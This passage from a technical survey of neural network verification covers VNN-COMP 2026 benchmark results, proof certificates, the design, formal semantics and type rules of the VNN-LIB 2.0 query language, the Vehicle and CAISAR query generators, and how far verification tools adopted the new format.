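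SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, has the known answers described in the previous section. Its networks encode random formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. A formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, a single ReLU unit can detect when this clause fails:

$$\max(0,\; c - a - b).$$

The result is 1 if $c$ is true and both $a$ and $b$ are false, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the output of one such unit per clause from 1 gives a final output that equals 1 exactly when the whole formula is true.

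A verifier can also choose values between 0 and 1, however, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause of this kind. A second output therefore adds up

$$\max(0,\; x) - \max(0,\; 2x - 1)$$

over all the variables. This expression is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query asks for a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. This construction uses one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, the same number as in Manino's networks, though the exact weights may differ.

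With this encoding, rounding can't plausibly turn an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one. If every variable is very close to 0 or 1 and a clause fails, the first output is near or below 0, far from the required 1. A disagreement therefore points to an error in a tool or in the encoding, unlike a disagreement on adaptive cruise control.

The 2026 results on these benchmarks and ViT were as follows, with *unsat* answers first, then *sat* answers and penalties:

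| Tool | SoundnessBench (60) | SAT ReLU (100) | ViT (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 123 / 0 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 111 / 0 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 | – |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 | – |
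| ACT | – | 1 / 50 / 0 | 200 / 0 / 0 |

On SoundnessBench, five tools proved the same 14 properties, and at least one tool found a valid counterexample for each of another 45. The remaining instance has no accepted answer, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year on it. Without that penalty, the α,β-CROWN team would have placed first on the benchmark, which it had proposed.

Avoiding penalties here is only limited evidence of soundness. CORA found none of the 45 counterexamples but received no penalty, because it gave no answer on those instances. Giving no answer is correct behaviour, but a tool that always timed out would also avoid penalties.

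The two benchmarks also cover only simple operators. SAT ReLU has a single hidden layer, and the competition's version of SoundnessBench uses fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU. Neither benchmark would reveal an error in a bounding rule for Softmax or for multiplying two tensors that both depend on the input. Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark includes vision transformers, so adding those models to the competition's version would be an obvious way to test claims like ACT's.

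Ladner and colleagues also plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in scoring. At present, a tool that wrongly reports *unsat* loses points only if another tool finds an exact counterexample. This condition made no difference on SAT ReLU in 2026, because several tools found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas.

### Proof certificates

Benchmarks with known answers test a verifier on selected problems, but a proof certificate would let a separate, simpler program check the verifier's answer to a user's own problem. The verifier ny can write such certificates for some ReLU networks.

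The toy network from the first section can serve as an example. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the query asks for $y_1 + y_2 > 3$. Its two ReLU units give four cases, where an active unit is one that passes its input on unchanged:

| First unit | Second unit | Bound on $y_1 + y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | $3x_1 - 0.5 \le 2.5$ |
| active | zero | $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 \le 1.5$ |
| zero | active | $2x_1 + x_2 - 1 \le 2$ |
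| zero | zero | $0$ |

The checker must confirm that the four cases cover every possibility and that each bound follows from the input limits. In the first row, multiplying $x_1 \le 1$ by 3 and subtracting 0.5 is enough. A similar method always works for linear constraints. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as $0 \ge 1$. The certificate only needs to list the weights for each case, and the checker can compute the sums in exact fractions.

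Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates based on this lemma to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). In their tests on networks for airborne collision avoidance, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra work.

Larger networks are harder because a certificate grows with the number of cases and can become very long. For the ViT networks, a certificate would also need checkable bounds for Softmax, which require more than weighted sums of linear inequalities.

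As with TorchLean's import script, a misread ONNX file would lead to a correct proof about the wrong network, so the checker should read the original files itself. Even then, most such proofs are about real-number arithmetic, so a certificate for the first property file of the 4,096 network would pass every check, but the input 0.0999 would still violate the property in ONNX Runtime. Ruling that out requires a proof about the rounded operations in the order the runtime performs them, and the ONNX standard doesn't fix that order.

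## 2025: the criticisms of VNN-LIB 1.0 and the design of version 2.0

The correct answer to a question about the 4,096 network from the previous section depends on whether the arithmetic uses real numbers or 32-bit floating-point numbers. VNN-LIB 1.0 doesn't let users choose between them, because every variable in a property file is a real number. Version 2.0, released on 14 December 2025, lets them choose, and it responds to several, but not all, of the other complaints about the first version.

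### The complaints

In a January 2025 paper, Cordeiro and colleagues criticized VNN-LIB as part of a longer argument that neural network verification needs better programming languages. Two of the paper's eleven authors, Guy Katz and Omri Isac, had co-written the 2023 description of VNN-LIB with Demarchi.

They list four problems. Roy and colleagues, who designed version 2.0, also list four in their paper of May 2026, but the lists overlap only in part:

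| Complaint about 1.0 | Cordeiro | Roy | In version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no formal syntax or semantics | yes | yes, as two defects | has both |
| only one network, with one input and one output | yes | yes | several networks, inputs and outputs |
| the author has to negate the property | yes | no | unchanged |
| files are far longer than the mathematics | yes | no | somewhat shorter |
| no link to datasets | yes | no | left to other tools |
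| no numeric types | no | yes | every variable has a type |

The complaint about datasets is that VNN-LIB has no way to refer to one. A network only has to behave well on inputs it could plausibly meet, but nobody has an exact definition of the set of all photographs of road signs, for example. Specification writers usually approximate such a set with small regions around the images in a training set, which can contain hundreds of millions of items. In VNN-LIB, they have to write out the numbers for every region.

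Cordeiro and colleagues also criticise ONNX for lacking rigour. When they checked in September 2024, its documentation described what convolution computes only by saying that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other operators, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow.

Version 2.0 began as a project by two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, with help from the original VNN-LIB team in Italy. In July, their supervisor, Daggitt, sent the community a first draft and offered to meet anyone with comments (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, 2025). The formal semantics was still in progress then. The December announcement includes numeric types and real-number queries, which the July summary doesn't mention, so these may have come out of the consultation.

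### The earlier example in the new language

The two-input classifier from the section on VNN-LIB 1.0 had to keep choosing class 0 when each input changed by at most 0.1. If its ONNX file has inputs and outputs of shape [1, 2], the query in version 2.0 is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

; each input within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.3)
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.5))
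(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.4))

; violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

A complete file also starts with a line containing the keyword `vnnlib-version` and the version number, so that a tool can recognise a file written for a different version and give a useful error message. (The examples here leave this line out, as the paper's examples do.) All network declarations come next, followed by all assertions. The assertions still describe a violation, and the answer is still *unsat*.

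The user supplies the ONNX file when starting the verifier, not in the declaration, and uses the name `f` to say which declaration the file belongs to. The names `X` and `Y` need not match any names in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues wanted queries to remain valid when someone re-exports a network and its internal names change.

The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order instead, which creates a small risk. Suppose a network takes the positions of two aircraft as separate inputs, both `float32` with shape [1, 3]. If a new export swaps them, the query will still load, but its limits will apply to the wrong aircraft.

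Declaring shapes also prevents limits written for one image layout from being used with a network that takes another. Version 1.0 allowed this because the file only listed 3,072 variables, so limits for an image with the channels first could be loaded with a network that takes them last. A 2.0 query declares either [1,3,32,32] or [1,32,32,3], and a verifier must reject a network with the other shape. The indices specify which element each limit applies to, which was ambiguous in 1.0 because it had two conflicting numbering rules.

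Version 2.0 files are still long because every comparison is between single numbers. An index must specify every dimension, so users can't set a limit for a whole row or image at once. In version 1.0, the image needed 3,072 declarations and 6,144 limits. Version 2.0 replaces the 3,072 declarations with one but keeps the 6,144 limits, so the file is about a third shorter.

The grammar also settles the status of the five assertions that some 1.0 tools rejected. Strict inequality, `(- 0.1)`, elements of multi-dimensional inputs and comparisons between outputs and inputs are all valid, with the new index notation. The conditional `ite` is not part of the language, so the condition that the lower of two scores is at most 0.5 becomes an `or`:

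```
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] 0.5) (<= Y[0,1] 0.5)))
```

Weighted sums are valid, and so are products of two variables, although few verifiers can handle such products. There is no `not`, division or sine. Equality is written `==` rather than SMT-LIB's `=`, and an ordinary SMT-LIB parser can't read the network declarations either.

Even people who helped write the version 2.0 grammar have published examples that break it. The paper's example of a query with two copies of a network names one of them `f-copy`, but the grammar in the same paper doesn't allow hyphens in names. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, print a sample query with comparisons such as `(x1[0,0] == x3[0,0])`, although the operator has to come first. Anyone can now show that these examples are wrong, which wasn't possible with version 1.0.

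### Queries about two networks

Under version 1.0, checking monotonicity meant building a larger ONNX file with two copies of the network inside. Version 2.0 lets the query declare the network twice. The toy estimator from the section on such constructions was

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x) - \max(0,\; 3x - 1.5),$$

where $x$ is the cut-off year of a database query, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A later cut-off should never give a lower estimate. The query for a violation is:

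```
(declare-network narrow
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network wide
  (equal-to narrow)
  (declare-input  B float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,1]))

; 0 <= A <= B <= 1
(assert (>= A[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0,0] B[0,0]))
(assert (<= B[0,0] 1.0))

; violation: the narrower query gets the higher estimate
(assert (> P[0,0] Q[0,0]))
```

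The answer is *sat*. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 1, the estimates are 1 and 0.5.

This single file covers every pair of cut-offs, which the earlier version could not do. The reader can also see what a violation is without inspecting the ONNX graph. The strict inequality excludes equal cut-offs, so the query doesn't need the earlier threshold of 0.01. An author may still want such a threshold for a network that is monotone, because the two estimates get arbitrarily close as the cut-offs do, and a verifier that bounds the two copies separately can't prove a property with no margin.

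The `equal-to` line requires the user to supply the same ONNX file for both names. A different file that computes the same function isn't enough. Without this line, a user could still supply the same file twice and get the same answer, but the verifier would have no guarantee in advance that it could reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this reuse to make verifiers much more efficient, though they give no measurements.

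The `isomorphic-to` statement is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a classifier before and after retraining. A user could then query for an image that the two versions classify differently. Neither statement may refer to a network that has such a statement itself, so a third copy must refer to the first, not the second. This rules out circular references without reducing expressive power.

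All the ONNX files for a query must currently use the same opset, and the verifier should report an error if they don't. This may be inconvenient for comparisons between old and new networks. The standard's developers are discussing how to relax the restriction for compatible opsets.

### Hidden values

A query can also refer to a value inside the network. For a digit classifier with a hidden layer of 64 units, the declaration could be:

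```
(declare-network digits
  (declare-input  image  float32 [1,784])
  (declare-hidden layer  float32 [1,64] "relu_1")
  (declare-output scores float32 [1,10]))
```

The string `"relu_1"` is the name of a tensor in the ONNX graph, and `layer` is the query's name for it. An assertion such as `(>= layer[0,0] 0.5)` restricts the query to inputs for which the first unit in this tensor is at least 0.5. Roy and colleagues suggest using this feature for attention mechanisms and for the encodings that pass between an encoder and a decoder. It is the only part of the language that depends on names in the ONNX file, so exporting the network again can break the query.

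### The type rules

Each variable has one of the numeric types that ONNX supports, and the operands of a comparison, sum or product must all have the same type. A constant must fit the type of the variable next to it, so 0.5 is allowed beside a `float32` variable but not beside an `int32` one. A comparison without any variable, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is invalid because nothing determines its type.

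The language never converts between types, even where this would be harmless. This causes a problem for a use that the paper mentions, comparing a network with a lower-precision version of itself:

```
(declare-network full
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network half
  (isomorphic-to full)
  (declare-input  U float16 [1,1])
  (declare-output V float16 [1,1]))

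(assert (== X[0,0] U[0,0]))           ; type error
(assert (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.01))   ; type error
```

The declarations are valid because isomorphic networks must have the same shapes but can have different types. The assertions are invalid, so the query can't require both networks to receive the same input. The query's author could add conversion nodes to one of the ONNX files, but then the verifier would again be checking an altered network. The other option is to declare everything as `real`. This accounts for the rounded weights but ignores rounding during the computation, and the author may have wanted to check the effect of that rounding.

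Types do help with counterexamples at the edge of the allowed region. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so an input with that value can fail an exact check against an upper limit of 0.1. In a `float32` query, the limit is also a 32-bit number. If the rules for reading constants round to the nearest value, the limit equals the input, and the input passes.

### What VNN-LIB needs from a network format

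A query's meaning depends on the ONNX file, and the meaning of an ONNX file depends on its opset. Roy and colleagues didn't want to release a new VNN-LIB for every opset. They therefore defined the language in terms of a "network theory", written $\Psi$, which lists what any network format has to supply:

| Required | For ONNX |
|---|---|
| element types, and the set of numbers in each | `float32`, `int64` and so on |
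| tensors, and the values they represent | ONNX's stored tensors |
| models, with the types and shapes of their inputs and outputs | the contents of an `.onnx` file |
| a way to refer to a value inside a model | the names of node outputs |
| a rule for when two models are isomorphic | a comparison of two graphs |
| the function that a model computes for each node output | the definitions of the operators |
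| comparison and arithmetic for each element type | for example, floating-point addition |

This works like an interface in programming. VNN-LIB uses only the items in the left-hand column, so a new version of ONNX can change the right-hand column without affecting VNN-LIB. For example, if ONNX adds another floating-point type, the new theory includes it and authors can declare variables of that type straight away.

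Each opset has its own theory. The query doesn't specify the opset, since the verifier can read it from the ONNX file. The same query can therefore have different answers for two files that differ only in their opset number. This could happen if the network contains Softmax, whose default behaviour changed in opset 13. The definition isn't specific to ONNX, so a theory for PyTorch's own file format would also work.

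### The meaning of a query as a formula

A query consists of a version $v$, a list of network declarations $N$ and a list of assertions $A$. Roy and colleagues define its meaning as

$$[\![\, v\; N\; A \,]\!](M) \;=\; \exists X.\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![\, a \,]\!]^{\Delta(N, M, X)}.$$

The double brackets stand for "the meaning of". On the left, $M$ assigns an ONNX model to each network name. On the right, $X$ assigns a tensor to each declared input, and $\exists X$ means that at least one such assignment exists. $\Delta(N, M, X)$ is a table with the value of every declared variable. The input values come from $X$, and running the models in $M$ on them gives the hidden and output values. These values make each assertion $a$ true or false, and the large $\bigwedge$ requires every assertion to be true. The query is *sat* if the right-hand side is true and *unsat* otherwise.

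In the monotonicity example, $M$ assigns the same file to `narrow` and `wide`. One possible $X$ sets `A` to 0.5 and `B` to 1. Running the network twice adds `P` = 1 and `Q` = 0.5 to the table. The assertions become 0.5 ≥ 0, 0.5 ≤ 1, 1 ≤ 1 and 1 > 0.5, which are all true, so this $X$ is a counterexample to monotonicity.

The formula makes explicit several conventions that users of version 1.0 had to know. It is true if some input satisfies the assertions, so a file describes a violation of the property. A counterexample assigns values only to the inputs, which removes the earlier uncertainty about missing or incorrect outputs. These values must have the declared types, so a point between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers can't be a counterexample for a `float32` query.

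The definition also provides a basis for proofs about software. For example, proving that a program simplifies queries safely requires showing that the formula has the same truth value before and after. Such a proof wasn't possible for version 1.0, because a query's meaning depended partly on custom.

### Queries over the real numbers

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, so a standard that required exact floating-point reasoning would have excluded most of the field. Accepting their answers for `float32` queries would have undermined the types. Roy and colleagues chose a compromise in which the author can declare every variable as `real`:

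```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
```

A query can use `real` even if the ONNX file contains 32-bit numbers, since only the shapes have to match. A user who chooses `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. A query can't mix `real` with other types.

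Formally, `real` needs no new rules for the query language. Roy and colleagues build a second theory, $\Psi_{\mathbb{R}}$, from $\Psi$, in which `real` is the only type and each model is interpreted as a real-valued function. The formula above then applies unchanged.

For the 4,096 network, the answer depends on the declared type. The first property file from the previous section is *unsat* with `real` and *sat* with `float32`, and the second is the reverse. Under version 1.0, two verifiers could give opposite answers for these files and neither would be clearly wrong. In version 2.0, the declared type specifies whether the property is about real numbers or 32-bit floats.

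The paper describes `real` as permission, but the formal definition is stricter. Under $\Psi_{\mathbb{R}}$, *unsat* is the only correct answer to the first file. A verifier that modelled floating-point arithmetic faithfully would return *sat*, which is wrong under this definition, even though its counterexample would work in ONNX Runtime. The competition checks counterexamples by running them, so it tests them in `float32` arithmetic even if the file declares `real`.

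### The proof assistant version and the parsers

Roy and colleagues also wrote the syntax, type rules and semantics in Agda, a proof assistant whose type checker rejects definitions whose types don't match. VNNLIB (2026) archived a copy in April as a Docker image, so others can rerun the check without having to find matching software. The network theory is a parameter, so the check covers the query language but not what any ONNX operator computes.

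For everyday use, a C++ library parses queries and checks their types, with versions for Python and Julia. According to the July draft, the team generates the parser automatically from the grammar, which should keep the two consistent. In the announcement, Daggitt claims speed-ups of up to 1,000 times but doesn't name the verifiers used for comparison or provide the test files.

The Python package can also convert a query to the format that earlier competition tools used internally, according to PyPI. This lets a team accept 2.0 files without rewriting its verifier if the query involves only one network and fits the old format. Another function expands a query into an "or" of "and"s, which can produce as many cases as the same expansion did under version 1.0.

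Daggitt describes three steps for upgrading a verifier: adding the library, changing the code that reads the property, and supporting the new command line. The December announcement offers students' help with this work. The command line reports a verifier's capabilities and lets other programs start any verifier in the same way. The standard also defines named subsets of the language, similar to SMT-LIB's logics, to describe which queries a verifier accepts.

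A verifier can comply with version 2.0 and still accept only queries about a single network. Roy and colleagues allow this on purpose, because requiring every new feature at once would discourage teams from switching. Support for 2.0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool can handle the monotonicity query above. Users can look this up in the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, which uses each verifier's own report of its capabilities.

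### Vehicle and CAISAR

Version 2.0 leaves negation, long files and datasets to programs that generate queries. A user writes the property in a more convenient language, and the program produces the VNN-LIB files. The two main programs of this kind are Vehicle and CAISAR.

The ACAS Xu networks show why such programs are useful. Their properties are in feet and other physical units, but the networks expect rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the "embedding gap". In Vehicle, a user can write a condition in feet and include the rescaling in the specification. Vehicle then has to convert the condition into a limit on the network's input, because a VNN-LIB query can only refer to values in a network, not to the distance in feet.

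Daggitt and colleagues, in a paper that they have since revised for version 2.0, explain how Vehicle does this in general. Their first example has two variables, $a_0$ and $a_1$, both positive, and a network that receives their sum and difference. Vehicle has to solve

$$x_0 = a_0 + a_1, \qquad x_1 = a_0 - a_1$$

for the author's variables. The first turns out to be half the sum of the network's two inputs, and the second is half their difference. The two conditions in the query are then:

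```
(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
```

Solving such equations one element at a time is too slow for images. The standard method takes up to about $n^3$ steps for $n$ variables, or 480 million for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. But most specifications describe the whole image with a single equation, such as "input = original image + change". Vehicle solves that equation for the entire tensor at once and works on smaller parts only if this fails.

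In tests on a laptop processor, Vehicle turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity, the time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which ranged from 100 to 6,000. When Daggitt and colleagues switched off the whole-tensor step, generating the robustness queries soon became impractical even for fairly small networks. These times cover only generating the queries, and verifying them can take far longer.

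Vehicle also removes unnecessary copies of a network. If a specification requires $f(a) > 0$ and $f(a) < 1$, a simple translation would declare $f$ twice, and the verifier would have to analyse both copies. Vehicle detects that both copies have the same input and keeps one, even if the equality of their inputs only follows from other equations in the specification.

VNN-LIB can only be used to ask whether a suitable input exists, so Vehicle still can't translate a property such as "for every output $y$ there is an input $x$ with $f(x) = y$", which mixes "for every" and "there is". According to its manual, Vehicle also requires conditions to be linear in the user's variables, although the published algorithm allows some nonlinear ones. The manual lists VNN-LIB as an output format, but Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle can run itself, so users of other verifiers have to run the queries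 separately and work out what the combined answers mean for the original property.

CAISAR connects to more verifiers than Vehicle and can make several of them work together. Its specification language extends WhyML, an existing language for program verification. Version 0.2 of CAISAR, from June 2023, added VNN-LIB output for nnenum and α,β-CROWN. Cordeiro and colleagues consider CAISAR's weaker type system a disadvantage. In Vehicle, a tensor's type includes its dimensions, so Vehicle can catch a mismatched image size before generating any queries.

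CAISAR (2024) automated the constructions that benchmark authors had been building by hand for properties that involve several networks. It generates a single ONNX file that contains the networks and part of the specification. Roy and colleagues' objection to merged networks applies here too, but the feature will remain useful as long as many verifiers accept only one network.

Both programs add another translation that could contain errors. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that Vehicle's translation is correct and leave a formal proof for future work. Version 2.0 makes that proof possible because it defines what the generated queries mean.

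### What stays undefined without a formal ONNX

The formula for a query's meaning relies on $\Psi$ to supply the function that a model computes, and nobody has yet fully defined that function for ONNX models. The definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 is therefore complete only if the meaning of ONNX is taken as given. Until the working group on a safety-related profile or someone else defines the operators, a proof about a verifier has to assume a particular interpretation of ONNX.

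The gap matters more for `float32` than for `real`. Over the real numbers, ONNX's prose determines what MatMul, Add and Relu compute, because the order of the additions makes no difference. In 32-bit arithmetic the order can change the result, and declaring the type as `float32` does not specify the order. Two verifiers could therefore assume different orders for MatMul, return opposite answers to the same query, and both be correct under their own version of $\Psi$.

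In the query language, an assertion can add three outputs with `(+ Y[0,0] Y[0,1] Y[0,2])`, and in 32-bit arithmetic the total can again depend on the order of the additions. The paper defines such sums "in the obvious way" from the addition of two numbers, without specifying the order. The Agda version has to specify one, so a developer can look it up there.

There is no such reference for the networks themselves. One could define $\Psi$ as whatever a particular release of ONNX Runtime computes on a particular processor. This would settle any dispute about a single input, since anyone with that processor could run that release on it. But it would help little in proving *unsat*, because a verifier needs rules that hold for all allowed inputs, and a fast runtime may add numbers in a different order when the batch size or the number of processor threads changes.

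## 2026: the first competition with VNN-LIB 2.0

Benchmark authors and tool developers had little time to prepare for VNN-LIB 2.0. Five weeks after its release, Matthew Daggitt and Edoardo Manino presented both versions of the language at a half-day tutorial in Singapore, according to VNN-COMP's website. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks, less than five months after the release, and didn't mention VNN-LIB 2.0. Also in May, Roy and colleagues reported that several leading teams had committed to supporting it. The teams submitted their tools in mid-July.

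The organisers didn't force anyone to switch. Ladner and colleagues list the versions that each benchmark came in:

| Track | Benchmarks in both versions | Benchmarks in 2.0 only | Instances in 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24 | 0 | 0 of 3,373 |
| Extended | 2 | 4 | 200 of 245 |

Every benchmark therefore had a 2.0 version, but only 5.5% of the instances required a tool to read it. For the rest, a tool could fall back to the 1.0 file if the 2.0 file contained a construct it didn't support. Ladner and colleagues say that the tools handled most of the 2.0 benchmarks. They don't list the constructs that caused problems or say which version each tool read, so solving an instance in the regular track isn't evidence that a tool can read 2.0.

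The regular track's benchmarks also had little need for the new features. Fifteen of the 24 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so they were first written in version 1.0. A program could probably have converted most of the old files to the new format. LinearizeNN, for instance, still has its skip connection. For benchmarks like this, the 2.0 files tested whether tools could read the new notation, but not whether they could handle several networks or inputs.

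Having two versions of a property also creates a small risk that they state different problems. A 1.0 file always declares real numbers, whereas a 2.0 file can declare `float32`. This difference can change the correct answer for a network like the one that adds and subtracts 4,096. Ladner and colleagues report no such case.

### The four benchmarks without a fallback

Each of the four benchmarks that came only in version 2.0 has 50 instances and a total time limit of 1.4 hours. The competition report doesn't describe them, so the following account of what they test is inferred from their names, sizes and the features of the language.

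The name `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026` suggests conditions that multiply variables together. (The "non-linear" part could also refer to the network or the car's dynamics.) Braking distance is a natural example, because it grows with the square of the speed. If a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$. A query could consider only cars that start with at least this much room:

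```
; X[0,0] is the speed, X[0,1] the distance ahead
(assert (>= (* 10.0 X[0,1]) (* X[0,0] X[0,0])))
```

At 10 metres per second the distance must be at least 10 metres, and at 20 it must be at least 40. The allowed region has a curved edge, so it can't be represented exactly by the lists of boxes that many 1.0 tools work with. A tool that replaced the region with one large box would also include a speed of 20 with a distance of 10, so it might report a violation from a state the query excludes.

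`isomorphic_acasxu_2026` appears to compare two networks with the same structure and different weights. For networks $f$ and $g$, a typical query would ask for an input $x$ and an output $i$ with

$$|f(x)_i - g(x)_i| > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference that the user will accept. All 45 original ACAS Xu networks have the same structure, so the pairs could consist of two originals or of an original and a retrained version. The organisers count 50 networks in this benchmark, which means either that some are not originals or that they counted pairs.

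`monotonic_acasxu_2026` appears to run one network on two inputs and check that the outputs are in the right order. The benchmark uses 31 networks. This is consistent with picking one of the original 45 at random for each of the 50 instances, which would give about 30 different networks on average.

Judging by its name, `smart_turn_multimodal_2026` has a single network that takes several kinds of input. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that receives an image as one tensor and ten metadata values as another.

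Some of these properties could probably have been written in VNN-LIB 1.0 by altering the network. The two-copy construction from the database benchmark would work for monotonicity, and a Split operator could turn one long input into several. Only 2.0 files were published, so the tools had to handle the queries directly.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of the 200 instances. The table gives *unsat* answers first, then *sat* answers:

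| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic | Monotonic | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 / 16 | 46 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 / 17 | 34 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 / 17 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 50 | – |
| CORA | – | 28 / 4 | 0 / 47 | – |
| NNV | 18 / 1 | – | 0 / 50 | – |
| n2v | 23 / 16 | – | – | – |

α,β-CROWN solved all 200, and no tool received a penalty on any of the four benchmarks, despite the apparent conflict between answers on cruise control.

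All solved instances in the monotonic and multimodal benchmarks were *sat*, so half of the 2.0-only instances tested the search for counterexamples rather than proofs. To refute monotonicity, a tool only has to find one pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order, which it can do by running the network many times. No tool proved any network monotone, so the results don't show whether the `equal-to` statement makes such proofs more efficient, as Roy and colleagues expect. A future benchmark could test this by including networks that are monotone by design.

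*Sat* answers test the file format better than *unsat* ones, though, because a tool that reversed a comparison or gave an input to the wrong network would usually return a counterexample that fails the organisers' check. The organisers accepted 347 counterexamples on these two benchmarks. Their checking program must also have handled the new features, because there was no 1.0 file to check against.

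The isomorphic benchmark is the better test of whether tools can prove properties. Four tools proved between 28 and 46 properties about pairs of networks. As with two copies of one network, bounding each network's output separately gives bounds on the difference that are too loose. For $f(x) = 2x$ and $g(x) = 2.1x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, separate bounds only show that $g(x) - f(x)$ is between −2 and 2.1, while its true range is 0 to 0.1.

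The PyRAT team credits what it calls relational zonotopes with letting the tool handle relations between inputs and networks. A zonotope writes every value in terms of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here $x = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon$, which gives

$$f(x) = 1 + \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = 1.05 + 1.05\varepsilon, \qquad g(x) - f(x) = 0.05 + 0.05\varepsilon.$$

The difference therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, and these bounds are exact. The bounds are looser for real networks, because approximating a ReLU unit usually adds a new unknown that belongs to only one of the two networks and so can't cancel. PyRAT proved 40 of the 50 properties, second only to α,β-CROWN, but found none of the four counterexamples that the other three tools found.

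PyRAT's team also says it added support for multiple inputs and took part in every benchmark, but PyRAT is missing from the multimodal results. Both can be true, because the organisers leave out any tool that timed out on every instance. PyRAT may have read the files correctly but run out of time on all of them.

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved any instances in the multimodal benchmark, and both solved all 50. Every instance had a counterexample, so a tool could have solved them without any rules for bounding the network's operators. Missing rules therefore probably don't fully explain why the other 11 tools solved none. Some tools may not have been able to read the query or load the network, and some teams may not have tried.

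### How far the tools had adopted 2.0

Ladner and colleagues conclude that tool developers "widely adopted" the new format, and they take this as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties. What they publish about the individual tools supports a more modest claim:

| Evidence of support for 2.0 | Tools |
|---|---|
| solved instances that came only in 2.0 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, n2v |
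| developer says the tool reads 2.0, but it solved no such instance | Agate |
| description doesn't mention a version | ACT, Bright, NeuralSAT, nnenum, SuperSimple |
| description specifies 1.0 | SobolBox |

At least six tools, from five of the 11 teams, could therefore read 2.0 files and use some of the new features. Agate would be a seventh if its developer's description is right. The five tools in the third row may well have read the 2.0 files in the regular track, but the published results don't show whether they did.

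The numbers of tools on the four benchmarks (five, four, five and two) probably understate how many tools could read version 2.0. Many teams seem to have skipped the extended track altogether. NeuralSAT's team, for example, lists only the regular track. Even the two extended-track benchmarks that also had 1.0 files attracted only four and five tools, all from the same group of six.

The voting fits this explanation, since none of the four benchmarks got enough votes for the regular track. But the two extended-track benchmarks with 1.0 files also fell short, so a lack of 2.0 support can't be the only reason benchmarks missed the regular track.

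The scoring gave teams little reason to support VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. A tool that read only VNN-LIB 1.0 lost nothing in the main ranking, because every regular benchmark had a 1.0 file. It could earn at most 200 of the 600 points in the separate extended ranking.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can fairly be called "widely adopted" among the benchmarks, since all of them had 2.0 files. There is evidence that about half of the tools adopted it, but there is evidence for only two tools supporting queries with several inputs.

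Switching to version 2.0 can be harder for some tools than for others. SobolBox, for example, uses Z3, a general SMT solver, to extract the input limits from a property file and check the output condition. This is convenient with version 1.0, which is close to SMT-LIB. An SMT-LIB parser can't read version 2.0, so SobolBox's developer would have to translate each file before passing it to Z3. The official Python parser could do part of the translation.

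### The move to 2.0 alone

The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027. They also want to simplify the competition's infrastructure by using the standard's command-line interface, which could replace the scripts that each team writes to run its tool. The plan is recent, since Ladner and colleagues cite web pages consulted in October 2026. They give no dates or detailed rules for it.

Without 1.0 files, a tool that does not recognize a construct will have no older version of the property to read instead. This need not be a serious obstacle for most current benchmarks, because their properties already fit into the old language. A team could replace its parser, keep the rest of its tool and still enter most of the regular track. Ladner and colleagues also list an OCaml parser, which was not among those Daggitt announced at the release.

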